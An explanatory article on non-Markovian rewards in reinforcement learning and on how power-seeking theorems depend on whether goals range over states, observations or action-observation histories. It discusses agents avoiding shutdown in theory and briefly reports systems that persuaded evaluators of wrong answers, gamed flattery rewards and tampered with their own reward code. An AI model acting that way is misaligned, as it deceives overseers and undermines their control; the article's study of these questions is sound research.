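# Non-Markovian rewards in reinforcement learning and what trained agents' goals are defined over

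## What does it mean for a reward to depend on history?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from the consequences of its actions. When the agent acts, its surroundings, called the environment, change in response, and the agent receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. Engineers have trained game-playing programs, robot controllers and chatbots this way.

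Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that the reward at any moment depends only on the current situation and the latest action. Many ordinary tasks break that assumption. If a robot should bring coffee only to people who have asked for it, the reward for a delivery depends on whether the person asked earlier. Researchers call such a reward history-dependent, or non-Markovian, after the mathematician Andrey Markov, who studied random processes whose next step depends only on their present state.

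The subject began in the 1990s as a practical problem in writing planning software. It now also matters for attempts to predict what trained agents will do, because those predictions usually depend on an assumption about whether an agent's goal concerns the state of the world, the agent's observations, or its actions.

### The standard model of a task

The usual model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a probability $Tr(s,a,s')$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The next state depends only on the current state and action.

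Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. It has only two states, high battery and low battery. The robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and on a low battery it can also recharge. Searching finds more cans but drains the battery. If the battery dies during a search, someone has to rescue the robot, which brings a penalty of 3 cans' worth of reward and leaves the battery high. The chapter keeps the other quantities as symbols. Suppose that each search brings in 2 cans and each wait brings in 1, that a search on a high battery leaves it low half the time, that a search on a low battery ends in a rescue half the time, and that $\gamma = 0.9$.

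A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The return is the total reward from some moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates discounting with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the interaction stops at the next step.

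The value of a state under a policy, $V_\pi(s)$, is the return that the agent can expect if it starts in $s$ and follows the policy $\pi$. An optimal policy is one whose value is at least as high as any other's from every starting state. For the can-collecting robot, try "search when high, recharge when low". Its values must satisfy

$$V(\text{high}) = 2 + 0.9\,[\,0.5\,V(\text{high}) + 0.5\,V(\text{low})\,], \qquad V(\text{low}) = 0 + 0.9\,V(\text{high}),$$

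which gives about 13.8 for a high battery and 12.4 for a low one. Could the robot do better on a low battery? Waiting there for one step and then going back to the rule is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 12.4$, about 12.2. Searching, with its risk of rescue, comes to about 11.3. On a high battery, waiting is worth about 13.4, again less than searching. No single change helps, and in an MDP that is enough to show that the policy is optimal. With $\gamma = 0$ the answer changes: recharging earns nothing in the present step, so on a low battery the robot should wait.

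### Why the theory prefers rewards without memory

The check in the last paragraph compared actions by adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of wherever the action leads. The Bellman equation states this for every state at once:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} Tr(s,a,s')\,V^*(s') \Big]$$

Dynamic programming methods exploit the Bellman optimality equation. One can start with any guess for the values and repeatedly apply the equation's right-hand side, and the values converge to $V^*$. This works because $V^*(s')$ is the same however the agent reached $s'$, so a planner can compute it once and reuse it.

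A reward that depends only on the present can also reduce the number of policies to compare. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that if the transitions and the reward both depend only on the present, and neither changes over time, some optimal policy depends only on the current state. The can-collecting robot has two possible actions when its battery is high and three when it is low, so there are six such policies to compare. If the best action could depend on the whole history, a rule for the tenth step alone would have to cover up to 1,024 sequences of charge levels.

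All of this fails when the reward depends on history. Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2006), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, give a very small example. A system has two states, off and on. From off, action *a* switches it on with probability 0.1 and action *b* with probability 0.5. From on, the agent can stay or go back. The agent earns a reward only the first time the system is on. At $\gamma = 0.9$, being in the off state before that first success is worth about 0.82 if the agent keeps choosing *b*, and 0.47 if it keeps choosing *a*. Being in the off state afterwards is worth nothing, whatever the agent does. So there is no single value of $V(\text{off})$ to use in the Bellman equation. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018), in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, note that existing solution methods rely heavily on the Markov assumption, with the possible exception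 of Monte Carlo tree search, which samples whole sequences of future moves.

Researchers usually assume memoryless rewards, largely because they make computation easy. Abel and Ho (2026) say in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that the history of reward in this field has had less to do with which goals a reward can express than with how well it suits dynamic programming. Ease of computation is a good reason to build algorithms on memoryless rewards, but it isn't evidence that the goals people care about are memoryless. Murphy notes that most of the literature assumes the reward depends only on the latest state and action or the latest transition, but says that in general the reward will need to be non-Markovian.

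### The coffee request

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2020) gives the example of a robot that should earn a reward for bringing coffee only if someone requested it earlier and nobody has served it yet. Suppose the state records only whether someone is asking for coffee now and whether the robot is delivering it now. If a colleague asked five minutes ago and is still waiting, the state is the same as if nobody had asked all day. Delivering a cup is also the same action in both cases, but the reward should be 1 in the first and 0 in the second, so no function of the current state and action can produce it.

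An agent that learns as if the reward were Markovian does badly here because it can only average over the moments when somebody is waiting and the moments when nobody is. Say making a cup carries a penalty of 0.3. If somebody is waiting at half of the robot's deliveries, a delivery nets 0.2 on average, and the robot learns to make coffee all the time. If somebody is waiting at one delivery in ten, a delivery loses 0.2 on average, and the robot learns never to make it. Gaon and Brafman describe these two outcomes, always or never making coffee, "regardless of the user's requests".

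Adding one variable to the state solves this problem. The variable is a bit that switches on when a request comes in and off when the robot delivers. The reward is now 1 for delivering while the bit is on and 0 otherwise, so it is a function of the current state and action. The robot is rewarded for exactly the same behaviour as before, and ordinary algorithms work again. Gaon and Brafman's other example, a reward for serving food only with clean hands, can be handled the same way by adding a variable that tracks whether the hands are clean.

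The same reward for the same behaviour can be non-Markovian under one description of the state and Markovian under another, so "Markovian" describes a reward together with a choice of state. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* makes the parallel point about the dynamics, treating the Markov property as a restriction on the state, which must include everything about the past that matters for the future. Murphy writes in an overview that rewards will generally need to be non-Markovian, but adds in a footnote on the environment's dynamics that the Markovian assumption loses no generality, because one can always enlarge the state until it contains the entire past. These claims are compatible because they rely on different descriptions of the state.

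Using the whole history as the state would be useless in practice, though, because the agent would never visit any state twice and dynamic programming would have nothing to reuse. With four situations and three actions, ten steps already allow $12^{10}$ histories, about 62 billion. The task is to keep only the part of the past that the reward depends on. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, pointed out that this is hard to do by hand, and wrote an algorithm that builds the enlarged MDP automatically from a logical description of the rewarded behaviour. A later method uses a reward machine, a small automaton that *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes as having just enough memory to make the reward Markovian again.

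### The formal definition

A non-Markovian reward decision process keeps the states, actions and transition probabilities of an MDP and changes only the reward. In the version that Brafman and colleagues use, the reward is a function

$$R : (S \times A)^* \to \mathbb{R},$$

where the star means "finite sequences of". It takes everything up to and including the latest action and returns a number. The value of a whole run is the discounted sum

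$$v = \sum_{i \ge 1} \gamma^{\,i-1}\, R(s_0, a_1, s_1, a_2, \ldots, s_{i-1}, a_i),$$

and the value of a policy is the average of $v$ over the runs that the policy produces. The policy may itself depend on the past. For the coffee robot, $R$ equals 1 if $a_i$ is a delivery and the sequence contains a request with no delivery between that request and $a_i$; otherwise it equals 0.

Definitions differ in which parts of the history the reward can depend on. Thiébaux and colleagues and *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) let it depend only on the sequence of states, so two runs through the same states earn the same reward even if the agent acted differently. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a looser model in which the agent receives observations, and both the reward and the next observation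 can depend on every observation and action so far.

A reward function defined on all finite sequences has infinitely many inputs, so nobody can write it out as a table. Gaon and Brafman therefore call the general definition too complex for practical use and consider only rewards that a finite automaton could compute. Brafman and colleagues specify the reward as a finite list of patterns, each with a value. At every step, the agent receives the sum of the values of the patterns that its history so far satisfies.

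### What a goal can be defined over

A goal domain is the kind of thing a goal assigns value to. Four domains matter most. Suppose the coffee robot sees the office through a camera, so it receives an observation $o_t$ at each step and may not know the true state.

- **World states**, $u(s)$. The goal assigns value to how things are: the colleague has a full cup. How the cup got there makes no difference.
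- **Transitions**, $R(s,a,s')$. The goal assigns value to what happens in a single step, such as a cup passing from the robot to the colleague. It can also charge for the action itself, for example for the electricity.
- **Observation histories**, $u(o_1, \ldots, o_T)$. The goal assigns value to the full run of camera images, so it can require that a request come before the delivery. Two plans that produce the same footage get the same value, even if one of them delivers decaf.
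- **Action-observation histories**, $u(o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_T)$. The goal assigns value to the footage together with the robot's own commands. It can tell apart two runs that look the same on camera, and so it can, for instance, put a value on the robot never having issued the command to open a certain drawer.

When the agent sees the full state, action-observation histories are just the state-action sequences of the formal definition above.

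A reward on world states also ranks histories, in a sense, because the return adds up rewards along the whole run. But the rankings it can produce are tightly constrained. A task with four states and ten steps has $4^{10}$ state histories, a little over a million. A goal over histories can assign any value to each one, whereas a reward over states has only four numbers, which together with the discount factor determine the value of every history.

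In practice, designers often have to compute rewards from observations. Murphy gives the example of a Minecraft agent that has to follow instructions such as "shear the sheep to obtain wool". The training code has no access to the game's underlying state, and even if it did, a single state or transition may not be enough to tell whether the agent followed the instruction. The MineDojo project therefore trained a separate model to score the last several frames of video against the text of the instruction, which makes the reward a function of a short observation history.

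### The task, the signal and the learned goal

*Finite Markov Decision Processes* formalises the agent's goal as the maximisation of total reward. This is true by definition for an ideal agent, but for a trained agent it conflates three things that can differ: the task the designer has in mind, the signal the training code computes, and the goal the agent ends up with, meaning whatever its behaviour is organised to bring about.

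A reward signal can depend on something other than what the task requires. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. The task was to give true answers, but the signal depended on how the answers struck a reader.

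An agent can learn an unintended goal even when the reward signal is sound. In another case from that report, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. During training, "collect the coin" and "go to that spot" had produced the same behaviour and so the same reward. In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), an incorrect specification results in specification gaming, while an underspecified one, where several goals fit the training data, can result in goal misgeneralisation. The two failures can also combine. The same document cites systems that were rewarded in training for small cheats such as flattery, and that occasionally went on to tamper with the code for their own reward.

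Researchers disagree about what kind of goal training tends to produce. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes three competing predictions for powerful AI systems: they will pursue reward itself, they will have a patchwork of habits triggered by particular contexts, or they will have an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Each of these would produce behaviour that scores well in training, so we cannot tell from high reward alone which one an agent has learned, or what its goal is defined over. An agent that reliably serves coffee on request might have a goal about full cups, camera footage or following a routine.

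Instrumental convergence is the claim that a few subgoals, such as survival, resources and open options, serve most final goals. Thorstad traces it to Omohundro and Bostrom in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) turned it into theorems about optimal policies in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. "Most" only means something relative to a collection of goals, and the share of goals that a subgoal serves can be very different for goals over world states than for goals over action-observation histories.

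## Why do claims about convergent subgoals depend on what goals are defined over?

Turner and colleagues counted reward functions over states and found that a majority favor staying alive. In the same kind of environment, the majority is larger when goals are defined over observation histories, and there is no majority when goals are defined over action-observation histories.

### Counting reward functions over states

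A reward function over the states of a finite MDP is a list of numbers, one per state. Turner and colleagues write it as a vector $\mathbf{r}$. They describe a policy by a second vector $\mathbf{f}$, whose entry for each state is the discounted number of visits the agent can expect to make there. The return is then $\mathbf{f}\cdot\mathbf{r}$. Once the agent has taken an action $a$, it can still produce some set $F_a$ of visit vectors, so the best it can do is

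$$V_a(\mathbf{r}) = \max_{\mathbf{f}\in F_a} \mathbf{f}\cdot\mathbf{r}.$$

Here $F_a$ depends only on the environment and $\mathbf{r}$ only on the goal, so we can hold the environment fixed and ask how many goals make a given action best.

The video game Pac-Man gives a simple example. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him at once. If he goes right, he can end up at a cherry or an apple. Suppose only the final outcome matters, and the three outcomes have values 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death gets the 10 in two of the six possible orders, and a fruit gets it in the other four, so going right is best in two thirds of the orders. The fraction is the same for any three different values.

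The general result rests on the same shuffling. Take a reward function and rearrange which states get which numbers. The full set of rearrangements is the reward function's *orbit*. Turner and colleagues say that most reward functions favour $a$ over $a'$ when, for every $\mathbf{r}$,

$$\#\{\mathbf{r}' \in \text{orbit}(\mathbf{r}) : a \text{ beats } a'\} \;\ge\; \#\{\mathbf{r}' \in \text{orbit}(\mathbf{r}) : a' \text{ beats } a\}.$$

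This holds if $a$ keeps open a copy of everything that $a'$ keeps open. More precisely, there must be a way $\phi$ of swapping states in pairs that turns every visit vector in $F_{a'}$ into one in $F_a$. Suppose some $\mathbf{r}$ makes $a'$ strictly better. Apply the same swap to the rewards, and call the result $\phi\mathbf{r}$. Then

$$V_a(\phi\mathbf{r}) \;\ge\; V_{a'}(\mathbf{r}) \;>\; V_a(\mathbf{r}) \;\ge\; V_{a'}(\phi\mathbf{r}).$$

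The left-hand inequality holds because $F_a$ contains the swapped copy of the best option under $a'$, and that copy now earns the reward that option earned before. The right-hand one holds because everything in $F_{a'}$ now earns what its copy in $F_a$ earned before. So each reward function that favours $a'$ has a partner that favours $a$, and no two share a partner. This means that at least as many reward functions favour $a$, the action with more options, as favour $a'$.

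In an MDP with many states, such exact copies are hard to find, and the agent must also be unable to reach the states behind either action by a third route. Turner and colleagues therefore prove another version for agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. For these agents, only the states where they end up matter, because the states they pass through on the way don't affect the long-run average. Most reward functions then make it optimal not to settle in any one particular state. A robot may pause in the middle of a room, but for most rewards it won't stay on that spot forever. An agent that enters the shutdown state can never leave it, so it has to avoid shutdown to end up anywhere else.

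The *power* of a state is roughly the average, over many reward functions, of the best return available from it. With rewards drawn evenly between 0 and 1 and a discount factor near 1, a state with no exit has power 1/2, while a state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. Optimal actions usually lead to states with more power, but not always. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a small environment in which one action leads to a state of power 3/4 and another to a state of power 2/3, yet the second action is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. This can happen because an action is optimal whenever it gives the highest return, even by a small margin, while power also depends on how large the returns are.

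The theorem covers only optimal policies in finite, fully observable MDPs, though Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold more broadly. It also gives every reward function in an orbit the same weight, but they note that people may be much more likely to specify some of these functions than others. For example, a designer writing rewards for Pac-Man will rarely give the highest reward to dying.

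### Agents that do not maximise

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption of optimality. They consider any procedure that takes a setting $\theta$, such as a utility function, and chooses outcomes with some probability. Let $A$ and $B$ be two sets of outcomes. In Pac-Man, for instance, $A$ could be death and $B$ the two fruits. The procedure is *retargetable* from $A$ to $B$ if any setting that makes it favour $A$ can be permuted into one that makes it favour $B$. If $n$ permutations do this and never produce the same setting twice, then every orbit contains at least $n$ times as many settings that favour $B$ as favour $A$. In the Pac-Man example, $n$ is 2, because one can swap death's value with the cherry's or with the apple's.

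An agent that picks the outcome with the *lowest* utility is also retargetable. Death has the lowest value in only two of the six assignments, so this agent tends to survive too. An agent that chooses better outcomes more often, but doesn't always choose the best, also tends to survive. An agent that goes to the ghost, whatever its setting, is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

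Satisficing agents, which accept any outcome that is good enough, can favour survival as much as maximisers do. With the values 10, 5 and 0 as before, suppose a satisficer picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3. When death is worth 0, both fruits are acceptable and the agent always survives. In the other four assignments, death and one fruit are acceptable, so it survives half the time. Averaged over all six assignments, it survives two times in three, as often as the maximiser, because two of the three outcomes still involve survival.

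In Turner and Tadepalli's analysis of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game full of traps, whether most goals lead the agent to stay alive depends on what those goals assign value to. The player has five actions at the start: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose that only "down" keeps the player alive. If the agent maximises a reward attached to its first action, "down" is best for only one fifth of random rewards, so most goals lead to death. If it maximises a reward attached to what is on the screen 1,000 steps later, "down" is best for most goals, because far more screens are reachable by staying alive. Turner and Tadepalli therefore list retargetability over actions, rather than over final outcomes, among the cases where their results are less worrying. They add that such an agent seems less useful.

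Turner and Tadepalli also argue that better learning algorithms are more retargetable. An older algorithm, DQN, never learns to leave the first room, so rearranging the reward can't make it fetch a sword from another room. An algorithm that explores well can learn to fetch either a sword or a key, and swapping the rewards for the two items changes where it goes. Concluding from this that real agents seek power requires assuming that different rewards produce different internal goals, an assumption they call speculation.

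### One choice under three kinds of goal

An example small enough to work out by hand shows why it matters what goals are defined over. An agent looks at a screen and first presses "stop" or "go". It then presses "red" or "blue" on each of the next two steps. After "go", the screen shows "ready" and then each colour as the agent presses it. After "stop", the screen goes dark and stays dark, though the agent can still press the colour buttons.

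If each outcome's utility is drawn independently at random from between 0 and 1, all outcomes are equally likely to be the best one. So if "stop" leads to $m$ distinct outcomes and "go" leads to $n$, an agent that plans perfectly will choose "go" with probability $n/(m+n)$. This probability depends on what counts as a distinct outcome.

Suppose the goal scores only the last observation. The last screen can be dark, red or blue. "Stop" leads to one of these and "go" to the other two, so "go" is best with probability 2/3. This case stands in for a reward over states, because if the agent stays forever in its final state and cares about average reward, only that state's reward matters.

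If the goal instead scores the whole observation history, "stop" still gives only one history, a screen that is dark throughout, while "go" gives four: red-red, red-blue, blue-red and blue-blue. The chance that "go" is best rises to 4/5.

If the goal is defined over the action-observation history, the agent's own button presses count as well. Pressing red-red and pressing red-blue in front of the same dark screen are then different outcomes, each with its own utility. "Stop" and "go" each lead to four outcomes, so the chance that "go" is best is 1/2.

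| What the goal scores | Outcomes after "stop" | Outcomes after "go" | Chance that "go" is best | Instrumental convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last observation | 1 | 2 | 2/3 | Moderate |
| Observation history | 1 | 4 | 4/5 | Strong |
| Action-observation history | 4 | 4 | 1/2 | Nonexistent |

The gap widens with longer tasks. With ten colour presses instead of two, a goal over the last observation still favours "go" with probability 2/3, because there are only three possible last screens. A goal over observation histories favours it with probability 1,024/1,025. A goal over action-observation histories favours it with probability 1/2, regardless of the task's length.

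The result does not depend on drawing the utilities independently. For any set of utilities without ties, "go" is best in the same fraction of the possible ways to assign them to the outcomes.

The result also depends on what the agent's sensors record. If the screen kept displaying the button presses after "stop", there would be four observation histories on each side, and 4/5 would fall to 1/2. The same happens in a fully observed world where every sequence of actions leads to a different state, because each state then identifies the actions that led to it.

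"Nonexistent" describes the collection of goals as a whole. An agent may still have a strong reason to press "go" if its goal is defined over action-observation histories but ignores the actions. Such a goal must give exactly the same utility to all four histories that follow "stop", which has probability zero when the utilities are independent random draws. Anyone who expects an agent's goal to ignore the agent's own actions therefore needs a reason other than the counting argument.

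### Why a goal over full histories can fit any behaviour

Whatever an agent does, its behaviour maximises some utility function over action-observation histories. One such function gives the agent 1 point at each step if it takes the action its policy prescribes for the history so far, and 0 otherwise. Following the policy earns the most points possible, so the agent maximises this function. Even a robot whose motors run on random numbers maximises a function over histories, one that rewards the particular movements it happens to make.

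The construction needs one change when episodes can end early. If the policy is to shut down at the first step, an agent that stays on loses a point at that step but could earn more later by following the policy from then on. The utility function should therefore give no more points after the first departure from the policy.

What goals are defined over affects a well-known family of arguments about rational choice, often called coherence arguments. Suppose a trader holds item A and pays a cent to swap it for B, then a cent to swap B for C, then a cent to swap C for A. The trader now holds A again and is three cents poorer. If the trader's goal is over which item it holds, no utility function can explain these trades, because B would have to be worth more than A, C more than B, and A more than C. The usual conclusion is that an agent capable enough to avoid such losses will act as if it maximised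 the average value of some utility function. It can then seem to follow easily that the agent will protect itself and gather resources.

But if the trader's goal is over histories, it can give the highest utility to the history in which it goes from A to B to C and back to A, and then it has lost nothing it cares about. AI Impacts points out that people are often in this position. Airline passengers who pay for a round trip end up where they started with less money, but this doesn't worry them because they wanted the trip. So the coherence argument gives no reason to expect self-preservation without a further premise about what the agent's utility is defined over.

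Defenders of the argument reply that it was always about outcomes in the world, and that training gives agents goals about outcomes. In almost any environment that scores later results, a learner that runs in circles does worse, so training would remove the habit. They add that a utility function assigning unrelated numbers to every possible history would need a table too large for any physical machine, so the agents people can build must have simpler goals. Both replies seem right to me as far as they go, but they have to be defended as claims about training and computers, because the mathematics of rational choice also allows a trader who likes going in circles.

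### Goals that depend on a few features

The shuffling argument has its own implausible assumption, that designers choose a separate reward for each of a trillion states. In practice, they reward features of the situation, such as dots eaten or touchdowns scored. If the reward for a state is a weighted sum of a few features, a designer can vary only the weights, so the fair comparison shuffles the weights among the features rather than the rewards among the states.

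The tendency to favor regions with more options sometimes survives, and even gets stronger, when rewards are defined over features of states instead of the states themselves. Suppose an agent on a grid can go left, to a region with two squares, or right, to a region with three. If the five squares have independent random rewards, the best square is on the right with probability 3/5. Now suppose the reward depends only on the shape drawn on the agent's square. The only shape on the left is a triangle, while the right has a circle and a star. If three different weights are randomly assigned to the shapes, the triangle gets the largest weight one third of the time. As long as at least one weight is positive, the agent heads for the shape with the largest weight, so it goes right two thirds of the time.

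The result fails in another grid, where the agent starts at (0, 0) and the features are its coordinates. Going left takes it to (−1, 0) and then (−1, −1), and going right takes it to (1, 0) and then (1, 1). The right is better if both weights are positive, and the left is better if both are negative. In either case, swapping the two weights leaves their signs the same, so it never turns a goal that favours one side into a goal that favours the other. The counting argument therefore doesn't apply, even though the two sides look like mirror images.

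The difference is whether the features respect the environment's symmetry. In the grid with shapes, swapping two squares and then reading off the shape gives the same answer as reading off the shape and then swapping the two shape labels. In the coordinate grid, the symmetry that exchanges left and right turns 1 into −1, which relabelling the coordinates can't do.

Defining goals over poorly chosen features can also weaken a strong tendency toward a subgoal such as survival. If the only features are "alive" and "dead", swapping their weights turns any goal that favours survival into one that favours death, so the two kinds of goal are equally common, even in an environment where rewards over individual states favour survival by a thousand to one.

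So the set of goals a designer might plausibly specify has to be closed under the relevant swaps. For example, an agent trained on the strategy game StarCraft II could be rewarded for a weighted sum of its resources at the end. If any weight is positive, a capable learner would gather that resource, which requires staying in the game. If all the weights are negative, it would throw its resources away and wouldn't care about losing. Whether "most" rewards here favour survival therefore depends on whether anybody would choose all-negative weights. Even then, the details of the game matter, since an agent with a huge starting stockpile might attack its opponent so that it could get rid of the stockpile undisturbed.

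The same condition explains why goals that ignore actions behave so differently from goals that include them. In the stop/go example, swapping the four histories after "stop" with the four after "go" turns any goal that favors one button into a goal that favors the other. But if the goal depends only on what the screen shows, the swap usually gives the four dark-screen histories different utilities, so the result is no longer a goal about the screen. The swap therefore can't be used when only goals about what the agent sees are considered, and most of those goals favor "go".

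### Goals over final outcomes, without adding up rewards

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, objects that the existing theorems, including those of Turner and colleagues, Turner and Tadepalli, and Krakovna and Kramár, rely on too narrow an assumption, that the agent maximises, or was trained to maximise, a discounted sum of rewards from separate moments. Bostrom's original claim was about a wide range of final goals, and many goals can't be broken into rewards for separate moments. The objection applies well to the 2021 theorems but less well to the retargetability results, where the parameter being permuted can be a utility function over whole trajectories.

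Tarsney's alternative is a finite decision tree in which each branch runs through choices and chance events and ends in an outcome. The agent has a utility function over final outcomes and gets no rewards along the way. From each position in the tree, it can bring about a set of *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Tarsney then draws the utility function at random from a distribution that meets three conditions. Shuffling the outcomes must not change the distribution, every range of utility functions must have some chance of being drawn, and the agent must almost certainly prefer some outcomes to others.

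Much of the original claim holds up. If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus others, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If it extends the other's set of lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will accept some risk to get there. Tarsney argues that survival often fits this pattern, because an agent that stays alive could usually get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing.

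That argument works only if outcomes exclude the agent's own actions. If the outcome includes the full action-observation history, living and doing nothing is a different outcome from being dead, so an agent that survives can no longer reach every outcome it could reach by dying. With such outcomes, each button in the stop/go example leads to four outcomes that the other can't produce.

The result weakens when the larger set contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one but not the smaller one itself. Suppose "up" gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. "Down" gives a choice between chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The first option under "down" is "up" with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped, and the second is an extra option. An agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 still goes up, and one with the opposite preference goes down. If the two preferences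 are equally likely, the agent is as likely to go up as down.

Some positions can't be ranked by power. With three outcomes, for example, one position might let the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely, while another might let it raise the chance of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that finds two outcomes perfect and one worthless gets 1 from the first position and 4/5 from the second, while an agent that finds one perfect and two worthless gets 1/2 and 3/5. Which position a random agent prefers depends on whether such agents tend to be easy or hard to please, and we can't infer that from ignorance about their goals. Tarsney concludes that convergence predicts most about agents with a real chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost for certain. In a world where even the strongest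 agents have limited influence and must give something up to seek more, it may predict rather little.

Tarsney leaves open what happens when agents also care about their own actions. An agent might dislike seizing power, so nobody could be certain that it would take the more powerful option. Tarsney suggests that agents might still tend to take it, since someone who doesn't know an agent's goals has no more reason to expect it to dislike power than to like it. That is plausible if such preferences are a small addition to a goal about outcomes. If the agent can value every combination of actions and observations separately, the tendency disappears, as it did when the agent's goal could depend on its button presses.

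## Which goals can a state-based reward not express?

A state-based reward has far fewer values to set than there are histories, so there must be many goals over histories that it cannot express. How much this matters depends on which goals those are.

Richard Sutton proposed the influential *reward hypothesis* in 2004, as Taha recounts in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" makes sense as an attempt to maximise, on average, the "cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". The signal is the reward, a single number. Sutton didn't specify what counts as a goal or whether the reward may depend on the past. The results below differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about these two points.

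### Three ways to state a task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and can convey it to a learning agent, Bob, only through a reward. The environment is finite and fixed, and so is the discount factor. Bob's policies pick one action for each state. The reward has to be Markovian. Alice can state her task in any of three forms:

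- **A set of acceptable policies.** All the policies in the set must have the same value from the start state, and every other policy must have a lower one. A looser version lets the acceptable policies differ in value, as long as each beats every unacceptable one.
- **An ordering of policies.** Alice ranks the policies, perhaps leaving some pairs unranked, and their values from the start state must follow her ranking.
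- **An ordering of trajectories.** A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions of some fixed length, and the discounted returns must follow Alice's ranking. She might, for example, prefer reaching the goal safely within thirty steps, or failing that a halfway point within twenty.

Their main theorem is that for each of these forms "there exist" pairs of an environment and a task such that no Markovian reward captures the task in that environment. Abel and Ho later restated this informally as the claim that every finite environment has some set of acceptable policies that no Markovian reward can express. That claim is too strong, because it fails in an environment with one state and two actions. Alice can accept one action, the other, or both, and in each case she can express this by giving a reward of 1 to each action she accepts and 0 to any other.

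### Exactly one of two

The simplest task that a state-based reward can't express has two states and two actions. Suppose a robot goes back and forth between two rooms, and in each room either turns the heater on or leaves it off. Alice wants it to heat exactly one room, and doesn't mind which.

Let $x_{on}$ and $x_{off}$ be the rewards for the two actions in the first room, and $y_{on}$ and $y_{off}$ those in the second. The robot starts in the first room and collects an $x$ reward at every even step and a $y$ reward at every odd one, so a policy that does $i$ in the first room and $j$ in the second is worth

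$$V(i,j) = \frac{x_i + \gamma\, y_j}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

Now add up the two policies that Alice likes, and then the two that she doesn't. Each sum contains all four rewards once, so

$$V(on,off) + V(off,on) = V(on,on) + V(off,off).$$

If both policies on the left were better than both on the right, the left side would be larger. The two sides are equal, so no reward does what Alice wants. Any reward that makes her two preferred policies optimal makes the other two optimal as well. The same identity holds for the returns of two-step trajectories, so the task can't be expressed in any of the three forms. Abel and colleagues add that no choice of transition rule or discount factor changes this.

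The return is the sum of the rewards at each step, and the robot's reward in the second room can't depend on what it did in the first unless the state records it. One extra bit in the state would fix this, and reward machines add such bits systematically.

The goal "at least one heated room" is easier to express. A state-based reward still can't express the strict version, which requires all acceptable policies to score equally, because if three of the four policies score equally, the fourth must match them. The looser version lets acceptable policies score differently, so Alice can give a reward of 1 for each heater turned on. Heating both rooms then scores highest, heating one scores less, and heating neither scores zero.

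A designer who wants one particular policy can almost always express that goal. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that she can give a reward of +1 for the action the policy prescribes and −1 for any other. The only exception, from Abel and colleagues, is a technical one where the task demands a certain action in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can separate two policies that behave identically from the start state. This doesn't seem to be a serious limit on what anyone would ask for.

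### Always move in the same direction

In another of Abel and colleagues' examples, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. The state is the agent's position, and the acceptable policies are "left everywhere", "right everywhere", "up everywhere" and "down everywhere".

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) explains why no Markovian reward makes only these four policies optimal. Under any Markovian reward, each state has a set of best actions, and a policy is optimal exactly when it always picks from that set. If "left everywhere" and "up everywhere" are both optimal, then left and up are both best actions on every square, so an agent that alternates between them is optimal too. For the same reason, no Markovian reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy.

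How much this matters depends on what Bob's position reveals about the direction he set off in. Suppose he always starts in the middle of the grid. Alice can then give a reward of 1 for each outward move along the row and column through the starting square, including pushes against the outer wall, and 0 for any other move. Bob gets the most reward by walking in a straight line, because his position on those squares reveals which way he set off. The task is still inexpressible under the formal definition, since "left everywhere" ties with policies that differ from it only on squares Bob never visits. In practice, though, Alice gets the behavior she wanted. If Bob can start anywhere, his position reveals nothing about his direction, and the zigzag problem returns.

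### Testing whether a reward exists

Given an environment and a task, linear programming can determine whether a suitable reward exists. As in the counting argument, a policy's value is the sum, over all states, of its expected discounted visits to each state times that state's reward. Each of Alice's conditions is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards.

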